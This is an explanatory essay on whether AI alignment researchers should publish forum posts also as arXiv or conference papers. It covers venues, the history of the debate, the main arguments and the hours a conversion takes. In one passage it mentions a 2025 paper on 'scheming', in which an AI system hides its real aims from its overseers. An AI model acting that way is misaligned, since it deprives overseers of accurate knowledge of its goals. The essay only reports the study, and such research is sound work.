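# Publishing alignment research both as a forum post and as a paper

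## What does it mean to publish alignment research twice?

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. They often publish the same work as both a forum post and a paper. The post appears without peer review on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. The paper usually appears first as a preprint on arXiv, the main server where machine learning researchers share papers before or without peer review, and may later be published at a workshop, a conference or, less often, in a journal.

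The two versions report the same experiments or argument. They differ in layout, tone, who reads them, and what the authors get in return. Writing the second version takes time, so alignment researchers disagree about whether it improves the work or mainly earns its authors credit.

### Four ways of combining post and paper

- Post first, paper later. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted a classification of the ways in which a measure goes bad once people start aiming at it (Goodhart's law), and David Manheim then worked with Garrabrant to extend it into an arXiv paper.
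- Both at once. In June 2022 a team released a survey of the field's literature as a preprint, *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), and as a forum post, *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*.
- Paper first, with a companion post, meaning a post that summarises or links to the paper. "Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions" came out on arXiv in December 2023, and an eight-minute summary with a link followed on LessWrong on 2 January 2024.
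- Post only. "models have some pretty funny attractor states", an 18-minute read from February 2026, drew 38 comments on LessWrong and links to no paper.

The steering post and the attractor-states post are both listed on LessWrong's *MATS Program* page, which collects posts connected with MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. At least nine entries link directly to arXiv. Most of these are short, taking two to eleven minutes to read, because the details are in the paper. Full posts can be far longer. "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector" takes 50 minutes to read.

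The arXiv links in the list undercount how much fellowship work is published as both a post and a paper. "Paper: Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible" has no such link beside its title, even though the title begins with "Paper". Work that is now only a post can also become a paper later, once its authors find time to write it up.

### Where the habit came from

Alignment research grew up outside universities. Transformer's critical feature *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI in 2000. From 2006 to 2009, he wrote a long series of blog posts on how to reason well, and in 2009 he set up LessWrong for readers who liked them. One motive, according to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, was the hope that better reasoning would help people think about AI. Meanwhile, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", David Krueger, an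 AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer.

A dedicated site, the Agent Foundations Forum, followed around 2015. The Alignment Forum replaced it, launching in beta on 10 July 2018 and fully on 29 October 2018 (dates from the *AI Alignment Forum* entry on the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement). *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) presented the site as a hub for technical research that would also make it easier for newcomers to start.

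The founders deliberately chose a forum over a journal. In *Welcome & FAQ!*, the site's guide, they argued that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to get researchers talking, but that a well-designed forum now offered immediate publication, easy linking and a way for many readers to rate quality. They hoped it would become the field's archive and library as well as its meeting place.

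By 2022 the field had produced many more forum posts than papers. *Understanding AI alignment research* collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers, or about three posts for every preprint, along with 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites and 372 full-length manuscripts that were not on arXiv. The ratio overstates the forum's share of research, since posts are more likely than preprints to be short and half-formed, but a newcomer who read only arXiv would have missed a great deal.

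Then many machine learning researchers joined the field. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. The newcomers were used to posting preprints, which most of machine learning had already adopted in place of journals, partly because publishers were slow and partly so that nobody else would announce the same result first. An author who wants to reach both forum regulars and machine learning researchers now has to follow two sets of conventions.

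### The places where work can appear

The table compares the venues. Its entries for workshops and journals describe common practice, but individual workshops and journals vary a good deal.

| Venue | Who decides what appears | Time until public | Main readers | Feedback to authors | In Google Scholar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Established users decide for themselves; moderators check newcomers | Immediate for established users | Alignment researchers and a wider lay readership | Public comments and votes | Patchily |
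| Alignment Forum | Members decide for themselves; site staff judge other submissions | Immediate for members; up to three days for others | Alignment researchers | Public comments and votes | Patchily |
| arXiv | Volunteer moderators | Six hours to about three days, unless moderators hold the paper | Researchers in machine learning and other sciences | None from arXiv | Yes |
| Workshop | Organisers and their reviewers | Weeks | Specialists at the event | Short reviews, talk at the poster | Usually, often through the arXiv copy |
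| Conference | Reviewers and senior chairs | Three months at the fastest | Machine learning researchers | Several written reviews | Yes |
| Journal | Editors and reviewers | Months, sometimes more than a year | Academics in the journal's subject | Detailed reviews, often in rounds | Yes |

Anyone can submit to LessWrong, but a moderator reads every new user's first post or comment before it goes live, and the *New User’s Guide to LessWrong* warns that the bar is higher for newcomers who write about AI. Rejected submissions go on a public page, usually with a reason. The standard reasons, which the moderator Ruby listed in *[New] Rejected Content Section*, include introductory-level material about AI, muddled reasoning and failure to engage with earlier discussion.

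Users who have passed this stage publish at once, unless their post scores too high on a test for AI-written text. Under the recent rules in *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy*, the site's software automatically rejects such posts, even from established users. Authors may include AI-written text if they put it in labelled blocks.

The Alignment Forum shares LessWrong's software and database, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong, but only members can post to it directly. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, it had about 50 to 100 members in 2021, and working on alignment professionally was not enough to become one. Non-members can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or site administrator promotes the piece, or they can submit it to the Alignment Forum and get a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation if it is rejected. The submission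 is live on LessWrong while it awaits a decision, so a rejected piece is still published, but without the Alignment Forum label and with fewer specialist readers.

arXiv moderators look at something narrower. They check whether a submission is in the right subject area and whether it looks like scholarly work, and if it does they do nothing and the paper goes up. By the account in *Volunteer Moderators*, the vast majority of submissions pass this way. (Forum posts in paper form have a bumpier record.) The timetable is mechanical. A paper that arrives by 14:00 US Eastern time on a Tuesday becomes public at 20:00 the same evening, while one that arrives on a Friday afternoon waits until Monday evening, according to *Availability of submissions*.

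arXiv's potential audience is enormous: Research Information puts it at more than five million users a month. So is the competition for their attention. For September 2026 Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported 40,363 submissions, twice the figure of two years before. arXiv limited how many papers each person may submit from 1 October, and October still brought about 42,000, by the count in Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is well over a thousand papers a day across all subjects. A new preprint needs something to point readers towards it, and for alignment work a companion post is an obvious candidate.

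Machine learning research gets most of its formal recognition from conferences, which are slow by the field's standards. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". According to Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, people have usually seen the big papers on social media by the time the conference meets. Workshops, which are one-day or two-day events attached to conferences, are usually quicker and have lighter review. Journals have played little part in alignment so far, but a team announced in *An Alignment Journal* that it is setting up a dedicated one, with Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute among its advisers.

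The last column of the table matters because many researchers use Google Scholar to find earlier work and count citations. Preprints qualify for inclusion, but a forum full of essays, announcements and fiction doesn't fit well with Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, under which a site must consist primarily of scholarly articles. The site's pages should also carry metadata giving each article's title, author and date.

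The evidence on how well Google Scholar indexes forum posts comes from the EA Forum, LessWrong's sister site. In a 2022 discussion, *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, a search specialist counted only about 48 EA Forum links in Google Scholar, and users noticed that some had the wrong titles. This was a single search of a different site several years ago, so it supports little more than the claim that Google Scholar indexes forum posts patchily.

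Getting indexed may be easier than the guidelines suggest. In the comments on *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a complaint that neither site helps academics cite its posts, the essayist Gwern Branwen described getting a personal website into Google Scholar with a handful of those hidden labels. Even without the labels, a PDF on an author's personal page should normally appear in the index within several weeks if it has a clear title, the authors' names and a reference list.

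### Release, review and credit

When researchers say they have "published" something, they may mean that they have made it public, that other experts have examined it, or that they now get credit for it. A conference paper traditionally did all three at once, which is probably why people treat them as one thing, but in alignment research they happen separately.

Release means making work available for anyone to read and build on. This takes minutes on LessWrong and a day or so on arXiv. If release is the only goal, a second version helps only by reaching readers who would not have seen the first.

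In a review, someone with relevant knowledge examines the work and tells the authors what is wrong with it. A preprint on arXiv looks like a paper, with an abstract and a reference list, but it gets no review there, since a moderator only glances at it and cannot send comments. The forums offer review after publication, from any readers who choose to comment. The Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* even describes readers' ratings of posts as a form of "peer review".

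LessWrong's standard advice is to upvote a post if you want to see more like it, so a high score reflects readers' interest more than the post's correctness. Comments are closer to real review, but they are optional, and even a popular post may get none. On the LessWrong list of MATS posts, "SolidGoldMagikarp", a 2023 post about strange words that make language models misbehave, has 208 comments. "Ctrl-Z: Controlling AI Agents via Resampling", a technical post from April 2025 that takes 20 minutes to read, has 128 points but no comments.

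A conference at least assigns reviewers to every paper it considers, though they may not read it carefully. Reviewing is obligatory, difficult and unpaid, and overworked academics increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT, according to Transformer. The organisers of ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, now condemn the practice in their ethics rules.

Credit for research can be a dated claim to have been first, a citation, or a line on a CV that a hiring committee recognises. arXiv supplies part of this without any review. It gives each paper a permanent identifier on announcement, and *Availability of submissions* rules out back-dating, so the identifier is decent evidence of who had a result by when. Google Scholar groups the preprint and conference versions of a work together, as its *Publisher Support* page explains, so authors lose little by releasing the preprint early.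 Acceptance at a conference adds the judgement of strangers, which university departments tend to look for.

Forum posts also earn credit. Votes add to a user's public score, and the Alignment Forum's staff are likely to offer membership only once several existing members are excited to see someone's work. This recognition may count for more than a workshop paper among alignment researchers, but it means nothing to a professor who has never opened LessWrong.

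Keeping the three apart makes it easier to tell where any improvement in the second version comes from. When authors turn a post into an arXiv preprint, no appointed reviewer touches the work. If the preprint is better than the post, the gain came from the authors' rewriting, extra experiments or comments on the forum. Conference reviewers can have contributed only to changes that authors make after submitting. If the text hardly changes but more people cite it, the second version has brought its authors recognition, and perhaps new readers, without improving the research.

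## What are the arguments for and against adding a formal version?

Alignment researchers have debated this on their own forums since at least June 2012, when LessWrong contributor Alyssa Vance published "Why academic papers are a terrible discussion forum". The debate resumed in August 2022 and March 2023, after more machine learning researchers had become interested in alignment, giving forum authors a larger potential audience outside the forums.

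### The 2012 exchange

Vance gave eleven reasons for avoiding papers, including that they take months or years to come out, that most people outside universities can't get them, and that almost nobody reads them. Vance also argued that academia selects for conformity, that its gatekeepers are strict and bad at their job, and that neither the people on LessWrong nor their ideas came from academia.

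Much of the debate that followed was about the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*, answered Vance point by point on the institute's behalf. ("Friendly AI" was the usual name for safe and beneficial AI at the time.) Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, conceded that the real discussion happened elsewhere. A three-hour conversation with three colleagues the day before had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could. But every new field works out its ideas in person and by email first, Muehlhauser argued, and the institute wrote papers for other reasons:

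- to reach busy people who use peer review to decide what to read
- to avoid explaining everything in person to each interested stranger
- to gain credibility with particular people whose opinion mattered
- to show that the institute could do serious research
- to push its authors into writing clearly and connecting their ideas to existing work.

Muehlhauser pointed out that producing original research was not on the list. The papers mostly repackaged ideas from forum posts and mailing lists, much as a paper converted from a forum post does now.

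Vance asked why the institute didn't just write for its own website, since most people read its papers there anyway. Vance thought a well-organised blog post with citations would have the same virtues as a paper, for little extra effort. Muehlhauser thought it would take much more effort than Vance supposed. Yudkowsky found it very difficult to write that way, and one of Yudkowsky's best-known essays, on which values to give a powerful AI, cited nobody, although philosophers had discussed the subject for centuries. An author who put in that work might as well turn the result into a paper.

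They also disagreed about whether peer review wins over sceptics. Vance suspected that scientists who dismissed the institute's work for lack of peer review would not take it seriously even if it were peer reviewed. Muehlhauser named Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny as people who had come to the subject through "Astronomical Waste", a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Another reader in the discussion had become much more interested because of Bostrom's papers, partly for their peer review but mostly for being clear, rigorous and self-contained. These are only three readers, and the third's experience is better evidence for writing carefully than for publishing in journals.

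Another objection was the time required. Vance knew of a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a year trying to get something published. Muehlhauser replied that students have to satisfy their advisers or get into particular journals, but the institute didn't. If a journal wanted 30 hours of revisions that didn't improve the paper, the institute would try another one. This is a good answer for researchers with secure funding, but it won't help newcomers who need a recognised venue on their CV.

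### Brauner's case for arXiv

In August 2022 the researcher Jan Brauner made a narrower proposal in a post called "Your posts should be on arXiv". A preprint goes up within days and is free to read, so Vance's complaints about delay and access don't apply to it. Brauner's main argument was that a preprint reaches more readers, because it shows up in Google Scholar and can be picked up by newsletters and recommendation tools for machine learning papers. Other researchers then cite it. Search results display those citations, which make the paper look more worth reading and so lead to more citations.

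Brauner added that a preprint has two smaller benefits. It establishes more firmly who had the idea, and it is easier to cite in a conference paper or Wikipedia article, where a link to a forum post can look weak.

Despite the title, Brauner thought that most LessWrong posts should not be on arXiv. Brauner suggested it for substantial research with an audience beyond the forum, such as Ajeya Cotra's draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Brauner thought an essay by Cotra on how AI might take over was a less natural fit and could go to a magazine such as MIT Technology Review instead.

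One commenter doubted that a preprint would do much except raise the author's status. The commenter argued that anyone searching for a topic in AI safety would find the forum post near the top of the results, and that a web page is easier to read and search than a PDF. But a former research consultant, who prepared summaries of evidence for government and industry, almost always left out anything that Google Scholar or a similar database didn't list. Both accounts can be right, because a formal literature search will probably miss a post that an ordinary web search would probably find.

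Other commenters discussed the effects of a wider readership. One liked being able to share work without signalling membership of a "somewhat weird group". Another pointed out that some authors deliberately avoid publicizing their reports so as not to speed up AI development, which makes extra readers a drawback for them.

The weakest part of the case was its estimate of the effort required. Brauner wrote that submission could take less than an hour if everything went well, but commenters soon reported that arXiv had rejected converted posts. Brauner later said the estimate applied to posts that already looked like papers, which is fair but leaves out many of the posts people would want to convert.

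### Krueger's case for writing for outsiders

David Krueger's "Publish or perish", from March 2023, went further and asked for papers at machine learning venues. It was a short, stylised account of conversations with safety researchers outside universities. According to Transformer's summary, the researchers gave three reasons for not publishing: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

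Krueger answered the first by saying that people they had never met might have useful expertise, and that more and more machine learning researchers were taking the risks seriously. Krueger's answer to the second was that they could learn or hire someone. Krueger treated the third as a problem of incentives and concluded that funders should make their money conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that existing academic communities can read and assess.

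Several commenters with academic backgrounds agreed that forum posts were hard for outsiders to use. One, who worked in mainstream machine learning, disliked academic writing but often found research on LessWrong even harder to understand. Another, who posts as Portia, had shown LessWrong articles to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others said the argument had too little code or mathematics behind it to judge whether it was wrong.

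LessWrong's reputation is another reason to add a paper. The site hosts posts on transhumanism and other subjects that many academics find strange. Krueger wrote on the forum, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that some established researchers put its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but feel certain. A paper at least lets people read the research away from the rest of the site.

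The funding proposal was less popular. One commenter objected that thousands of academics already had to produce legible outputs to get paid, and asked what another dozen would add. Someone replied that those academics were not getting paid for the right kind of work.

### Byrnes's case against

Steven Byrnes made the fullest case against Krueger's position in the comments. Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it, and had no immediate plans to write one.

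Byrnes began by pointing out that getting a paper into a machine learning conference takes time the author could spend on research, which is worthwhile for some projects but not others. He argued that funders should push everyone towards papers only if nearly everyone is writing too few, and he didn't think Krueger had shown that.

Byrnes then split a researcher's work into three activities: figuring things out, explaining them to people who already worry about catastrophic risk from AI, and explaining them to machine learning researchers. Byrnes considered the third worth doing but leaned towards thinking that the field already did slightly too much of it. Byrnes argued that Krueger and others in computer science departments did it all the time and would keep doing it, and that they and a few curious outsiders willing to learn the jargon would spread good ideas beyond the forums.

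Byrnes thought that aiming at a conference would cut the first two activities by half or more for some people and projects. The loss would be larger still if it changed what people chose to work on, because somebody who needs a conference paper has a reason to avoid questions that reviewers won't recognise or that don't lead to a tidy experiment. Byrnes compared alignment to climate modelling, where modellers should spend most of their time improving models with other modellers, in their own jargon, while other people write the popular books.

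Even if the field did neglect machine learning researchers, Byrnes didn't think peer review would fix this. Many conference papers get few readers, and a blog post written without alignment jargon would be about as likely to reach machine learning researchers and would take "absurdly less time". For an author who wanted something citable, Byrnes thought that putting a paper on arXiv and skipping the conference was sometimes a great choice.

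Byrnes wrote posts specifically for neuroscientists and emailed researchers for comments before publishing posts about their work. Byrnes felt confident that, as a result, far more neuroscientists knew the ideas than if the same hours had gone into journal papers. When Byrnes asked authors detailed questions about their peer-reviewed papers, some remarked that perhaps nobody else, apart from collaborators and referees, had ever read the papers so closely.

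Brain Inspired's *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022) offers some outside support for this. The host of the podcast, which covers neuroscience and AI, interviewed Byrnes for an hour and a half about his work, including a series of blog posts on brain-like AI. But neither the interview nor Byrnes's impression shows what the same effort on journal papers would have achieved. David Manheim, co-author of the Goodhart's law paper, replied that Byrnes was unusually proactive and already had a PhD. A newcomer who sends the same emails without a PhD or a publication may not get an answer.

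### Manheim's answer: publication as a public good

Manheim thought Byrnes was doing the wrong calculation. Publication is a public good, meaning most of the benefit goes to people other than the author. Authors who consider only what they themselves gain and lose will therefore publish too little.

Suppose that writing a paper takes *c* hours of work, and that the paper is worth *b* hours of work to its author and *e* to everybody else. A self-interested author will write it if *b* > *c*, but it is worth writing overall if *b* + *e* > *c*. Self-interested authors therefore won't write worthwhile papers for which *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *e*. A hypothetical paper that takes 100 hours and is worth 60 to its author and 80 to other people falls in this range.

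Byrnes replied that incentives already pushed the other way. Grants, jobs and status come from "legible signs of progress", so researchers have a motive to produce too many of these signs and too little actual progress. Academics complain about colleagues who exaggerate results, chase fashionable topics or split one finding into several papers.

Research is a public good too, and an author who spends 100 hours on a paper may have given up 100 hours of research that other people would have used. If *f* is the loss to those people, the paper is worth writing if *b* + *e* > *c* + *f*, and authors who ignore everybody else will write too few papers only if *e* is larger than *f*. Manheim assumes that it usually is. Byrnes thinks *f* is often very large, especially when the prospect of a conference has led the author to choose a less important question.

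Manheim also argued that many forum posts are too unclear even for their intended readers. Writing a clearer post would help those readers, and the author could then produce a paper with much less extra work. Manheim's further argument was that researchers easily overrate work that nobody has checked. They may believe they are making "actual progress" when a reviewer would quickly show that somebody else had already done the work or that the argument was flawed.

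Manheim also worried that researchers who had never written a peer-reviewed paper lacked the experience to judge the trade-off, and would never develop the skills to change course later. Even so, Manheim suggested that authors start with arXiv, which gives them much of the benefit without the burden of review. They can also submit the preprint to a journal and read the reviews before deciding whether to finish the process. Byrnes also approved of arXiv in some cases, so the two disagreed most about conferences and journals.

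### Does staying on the forum protect a researcher's territory?

Krueger's post also made the cynical suggestion that researchers who don't publish surround their work with a "moat". Anyone interested in the same problem has to go through them, and no stronger rival criticizes their results or overtakes them.

One commenter found this puzzling, because anybody can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, while journals seemed better protected by their paywalls and cryptic style. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, agreed and added that forum authors are more exposed, because the rules of academic prestige let another researcher take an idea from LessWrong, publish it formally and collect the citations. Brauner had made a similar point the year before as a reason to use arXiv.

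Kokotajlo thought people were sincere when they said that formatting their work for academia takes too much time to be worth it. They might be right, or they might be exaggerating how much time it takes because the process is boring and frustrating. Kokotajlo found either explanation much more plausible than a wish to keep rivals out.

Krueger answered that the suggestion was about incentives, not an accusation of bad motives. Researchers who stay on the forum avoid competition whether or not they mean to, and more competition would give them more reason to write clearly. Most of Kokotajlo's reply doesn't apply to this weaker claim, because a post can be open to everybody and still be so hard for outsiders to follow that few people challenge it. But Krueger gave no example of a researcher who had benefited in this way, and the risk of losing credit creates an opposing incentive.

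In a later comment, Kokotajlo agreed with Krueger and Manheim that more LessWrong researchers should make their work publishable and get it published.

### How it looks from outside the forums

The complaint also comes from outside the forum. Celia Ford reports in Transformer that researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. They say the newcomers "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues, and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

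If that is true, it strengthens Manheim's side, because time spent reinventing a method is also lost research time. Ford's article names no particular method and doesn't say how often this happens. Yudkowsky's essay without citations is one example of a forum author repeating earlier work. A commenter under Krueger's post gave another, saying that LessWrong users were discussing language models as complex dynamical systems, apparently without realising that others had done so before them.

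Putting work on arXiv does not prevent duplication, though, because arXiv doesn't check whether authors have read the earlier work, wherever it was published. Manheim posted a paper there on "dynamic safety envelopes" without knowing that others had already gone further, including Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who published much of his work informally. Manheim later judged that the paper should not have been on arXiv.

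Ford also describes a 2025 paper on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people who oversee it. The paper warns that research on the subject could repeat the mistakes of the scientists who tried to teach language to apes half a century ago. It says most of the worrying claims came from a small, close group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. Those claims were mostly in papers, so formal publication had not prevented this insularity. Outside reviewers might help, but only if they don't share the group's assumptions.

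On the other side, Marius Hobbhahn has complained that conference reviews take three months. That is a reason not to wait for a conference before releasing anything, but hardly any alignment researchers now do that. It is a weaker argument against submitting a paper after the post is public, when the paper takes up only the authors' own time. Some researchers are reluctant to spend even that. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that somebody who expects artificial general intelligence to take off within two years may feel that "we can't be standing around writing".

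A former neuroscientist who had moved to LessWrong argued that other sciences should instead copy the forum. Experts discuss journal articles in private, so most readers never see the criticism, whereas comments on a post are public and arrive within days. The commenter treated rigour as a separate issue and suggested that tags could handle it by distinguishing long, careful work from quick notes. They blamed "cultural lock-in" for neuroscience's failure to switch. But a post gets quick, public criticism only if qualified people comment on it.

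### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

In 2023, people on the EA Forum argued at length about whether forum posts or papers get more readers. One participant claimed that a serious forum post gets about ten times as many readers as a paper that took the same effort, and that almost nobody searches academic databases. Two academics said that they searched them routinely. Another participant estimated that a peer-reviewed paper averages around 30 citations and gets ten to a hundred times as many reads as citations, which would mean hundreds or thousands of readers. None of them compared the readership of similar posts and papers.

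Readership counts would answer only part of the question. One of the academics pointed out that authors can reach both audiences by writing a paper and linking to it from the forum. The same academic thought that a single reading by the world's leading expert was worth far more than one by an average forum user. The first participant replied that link posts lose about 80% of their readers when they link to a long PDF, again without showing data. A commenter suggested an experiment in which policymakers would assess the same content as a preprint and as a forum post. That would measure how much the format itself affects credibility, which Vance and Muehlhauser had disagreed about in 2012.

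How much a paper takes away from other research is also a factual question. A few authors have logged their hours, but it is much harder to measure what they would have discovered in that time. Byrnes estimated that a conference paper could halve a researcher's other output, but he was making a judgement about some people and projects, without data. No one in these exchanges has traced how often ideas from the forums reach machine learning through people like Krueger, either. Unexpected evidence on either point should change some people's views.

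Other disagreements are about values and would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. One is how much unpaid work researchers owe to strangers. Manheim judges a paper by its benefit to the whole field, and by that standard an author may have a duty to write it even if it does nothing for their career. Another is how far the field should go to earn outsiders' trust. Transformer treats that trust as something the field needs, since its work affects everybody, while the researchers in Krueger's dialogue mainly wanted to get on with their projects.

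How soon powerful AI will arrive is a factual question, but agreeing on the answer wouldn't settle whether to write a paper either. Hilton's hypothetical researcher has two years left and stops writing papers. Kokotajlo drew the opposite conclusion from a similar belief, writing that the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and "now we are out of time so the time is right".

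## How many hours does it take to turn a post into a paper?

Turning a post into a conceptual paper takes about 100 to 150 hours, judging by the few alignment researchers who have given figures. Only one of them, Issa Rice, kept a log. Rice spent 89 hours converting a forum post on "highly reliable agent designs", MIRI's programme for designing AI systems whose reasoning people could depend on. Rice's co-author, David Manheim, guessed 20 to 60 hours for his own share. Rice thought the original post had taken less than 20 hours to write, so the conversion took at least five times as long. But the figure for the post leaves out most of the reading and thinking behind it, which Rice had done as part of a larger project.

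### The figures from alignment researchers

Rice and Manheim gave their figures in the comments on Brauner's 2022 post. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and David Holmes, who had 28 papers on arXiv, gave figures there for smaller parts of the job. Several of these figures concern LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine learning papers use.

| Work | What the figure covers | Hours or cost | Who gave it | Logged or guessed |
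|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent designs post | Writing the post | Under 20 hours | Rice | Guessed |
| Agent designs paper | Rice's part of the conversion | 89 hours | Rice | Logged |
| Agent designs paper | Manheim's part of the conversion | 20 to 60 hours | Manheim | Guessed |
| Goodhart's law post | Comments and discussion around the post | About 50 hours | Manheim | Guessed |
| Goodhart's law paper | New material, LaTeX, diagrams and polishing | About 100 hours | Manheim | Guessed |
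| MTAIR report | Editing a series of posts into one report | A couple of thousand dollars, or a few dozen hours | Manheim | Approximate price, guessed hours |
| Nanda's "grokking" post | Moving the text into LaTeX | About $200 | Nanda | Price paid |
| Any finished paper | Uploading it to arXiv | Under 15 minutes | Holmes | Guessed from experience |
| A post that already looks like a paper | Making a PDF and uploading it | Under an hour | Brauner | Guessed |

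Manheim's guesses call for some caution. Before Rice replied, Manheim had guessed that the agent designs post took up to 50 hours and the conversion about 100. The first guess was more than double Rice's. The second was close to Rice's 89 hours, but Manheim had forgotten to include their own time and, with some surprise, revised the total to about 150. Adding Manheim's 20 to 60 hours to Rice's 89 gives 109 to 149, so 150 is the top of the range unless Manheim was also counting the post. The 100 hours for the Goodhart's law paper is another guess from memory, and includes time spent by Manheim, Garrabrant and the people who helped them edit and proofread.

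Manheim worked on all three papers, and none reports new experiments. An empirical post that needs an extra baseline or a test on a second model could take much longer to convert. The table also leaves out people who gave up halfway.

The MTAIR report took by far the least time to convert for its size. Manheim guessed that MTAIR, a project to map the arguments about risks from advanced AI, took 1,000 to 3,000 hours altogether. Editing the posts into a report added a few per cent at most. The team didn't typeset the text in LaTeX, and they used screenshots of the diagrams instead of redrawing them. The time a conversion takes seems to depend less on the size of the project than on how closely the posts already resemble a paper and how polished the authors want the result to be.

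The smallest figures don't include the writing. Nanda's $200 paid for the layout of a post on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. arXiv still rejected the formatted version. Holmes's figure of 15 minutes covers only the work done after the paper is finished.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, suggested as a rule of thumb that content that took less than 300 hours to create probably shouldn't go on arXiv. Manheim replied that the Goodhart's law post had taken well under 300 hours of specific work, though much more than that in earlier thinking and discussion. The rule is hard to apply if authors can't agree on when the work began.

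### Which of those hours improve the paper?

Manheim thought much of the time on the agent designs paper went into writing more text, making figures and adding citations, and that all of these were valuable. Manheim saw no such value in making the prose more scholarly, adjusting LaTeX margins or struggling with TikZ, LaTeX's language for drawing diagrams. Neither author recorded how many hours went into each kind of work.

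Some tasks combine work that improves the paper with work that only formats it. A new diagram may make an argument easier to follow, but the time spent positioning its arrows doesn't help the reader. Finding related work to cite can change a paper's claims, but it also means formatting the references to a conference's requirements, which has no effect on the claims.

The Goodhart's law paper gained the most obvious new content, because Manheim disagreed with parts of Garrabrant's post and extended it to cover those points. In the comments on *Publish or perish*, Manheim described both papers as "very significantly rewritten and expanded". Further experiments and a proper literature review would also count as new content. An author might have wanted to do this kind of work even if nobody had asked for a paper.

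Krueger would probably count more of the hours as useful. When commenters described academic standards as hoops to jump through, Krueger partly agreed but thought they were missing the standards' value to academics. A familiar structure lets a reviewer find the method and the main result quickly. Manheim can still fairly say that the change of style added nothing to the substance, since this benefit goes to readers who know the conventions.

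Authors can delegate some of the work that adds nothing. Brauner had used a freelancer to make publications look good in LaTeX, and suggested that the communications staff at FAR.AI might help busy researchers. One commenter wondered whether somebody could work full-time on converting the best forum research into papers, so that each author wouldn't have to learn the process. The developer of a LessWrong feature for exporting posts as academic-looking PDFs shelved it when it was nearly finished. Another user asked for an editable LaTeX file instead of a PDF because they expected to use very different language in a paper, and an export feature wouldn't have helped with that rewriting.

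### How long does formatting take in other sciences?

Studies of journal authors suggest that formatting alone explains only a small part of Rice's 89 hours. In *Scientific sinkhole*, LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2019) surveyed 372 people who had submitted at least one paper in 2017. Respondents spent a median of 14 hours formatting each manuscript, from first submission to publication, at a cost of US$477 in wages. This came to 52 hours per person per year. Respondents were told to leave out writing, editing and statistical analysis.

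Fourteen hours would be 16% of Rice's total. The initial formatting took a median of four hours, which is a closer match for an arXiv preprint because it doesn't have to meet a journal's requirements afterwards. But these respondents were formatting manuscripts that already read like papers, and a forum post needs more changes. Even if Rice needed 28 hours for formatting, more than two thirds of the logged time would be left for other work.

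The survey's wage figure of US$477 for 14 hours works out to about $34 an hour. At that rate, Nanda's $200 bill would cover roughly six hours of formatting.

LeBlanc and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts and social media, so people annoyed about formatting may have been more likely to answer, and 60% of respondents were in Canada. Jiang, Lerrigo and colleagues (2019), in *The high resource impact of reformatting requirements for scientific papers*, drew a better sample. They picked 288 recent papers at random from 96 biomedical journals and got answers from 206 authors. Of the papers, 57% had first gone to another journal that did not accept them. Among the authors who had to resubmit, 65% spent at least eight hours reformatting, and about 20% said reformatting alone delayed them by more than three months.

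Most of these authors spent little time adjusting references. Many spent more time on online submission forms, where they had to re-enter every author's contact details and disclosures. Jiang and colleagues estimated the worldwide cost of reformatting at $1.1 billion a year, but they did so by applying their American biomedical results to 2.3 million papers across all fields.

Reformatting takes longest when the next venue has a lower word limit, as *Saving time and money in biomedical publishing* points out. Machine learning authors face the same problem with page limits. To cut two pages, they have to decide which results to drop or move to an appendix, and that is as much editing as formatting.

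### What does a fellowship scholar give up?

A scholar who works 40 hours a week on a ten-week fellowship has 400 hours in all. A conversion that takes Rice's 89 hours would use 22% of that time, a little over two weeks. One that takes 150 hours would use 38%, or nearly four weeks.

In those two weeks, the scholar could have repeated the main experiment on another model or followed up an odd result. They could also have written four more posts at Rice's pace, if they had enough research for them. With 150 hours, they might have started a second small project.

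Hendrycks's minimum makes the schedule even tighter. A scholar who spends 300 hours on research and 89 on the conversion has 11 hours left for everything else, including writing the original post. If the conversion takes 150 hours, the work runs more than a week past the end of the fellowship.

Two people shared the 150 hours of work, so a scholar with an active co-author would spend less time than that. A first-time author working alone might spend more. Manheim admitted he may have underestimated how much effort it takes newcomers to learn academic writing, although they could get a lot of help from peers.

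For a short project, the 38% covers only a preprint, but it is already most of the way to the halving that Byrnes feared from conferences.

### What does peer review add?

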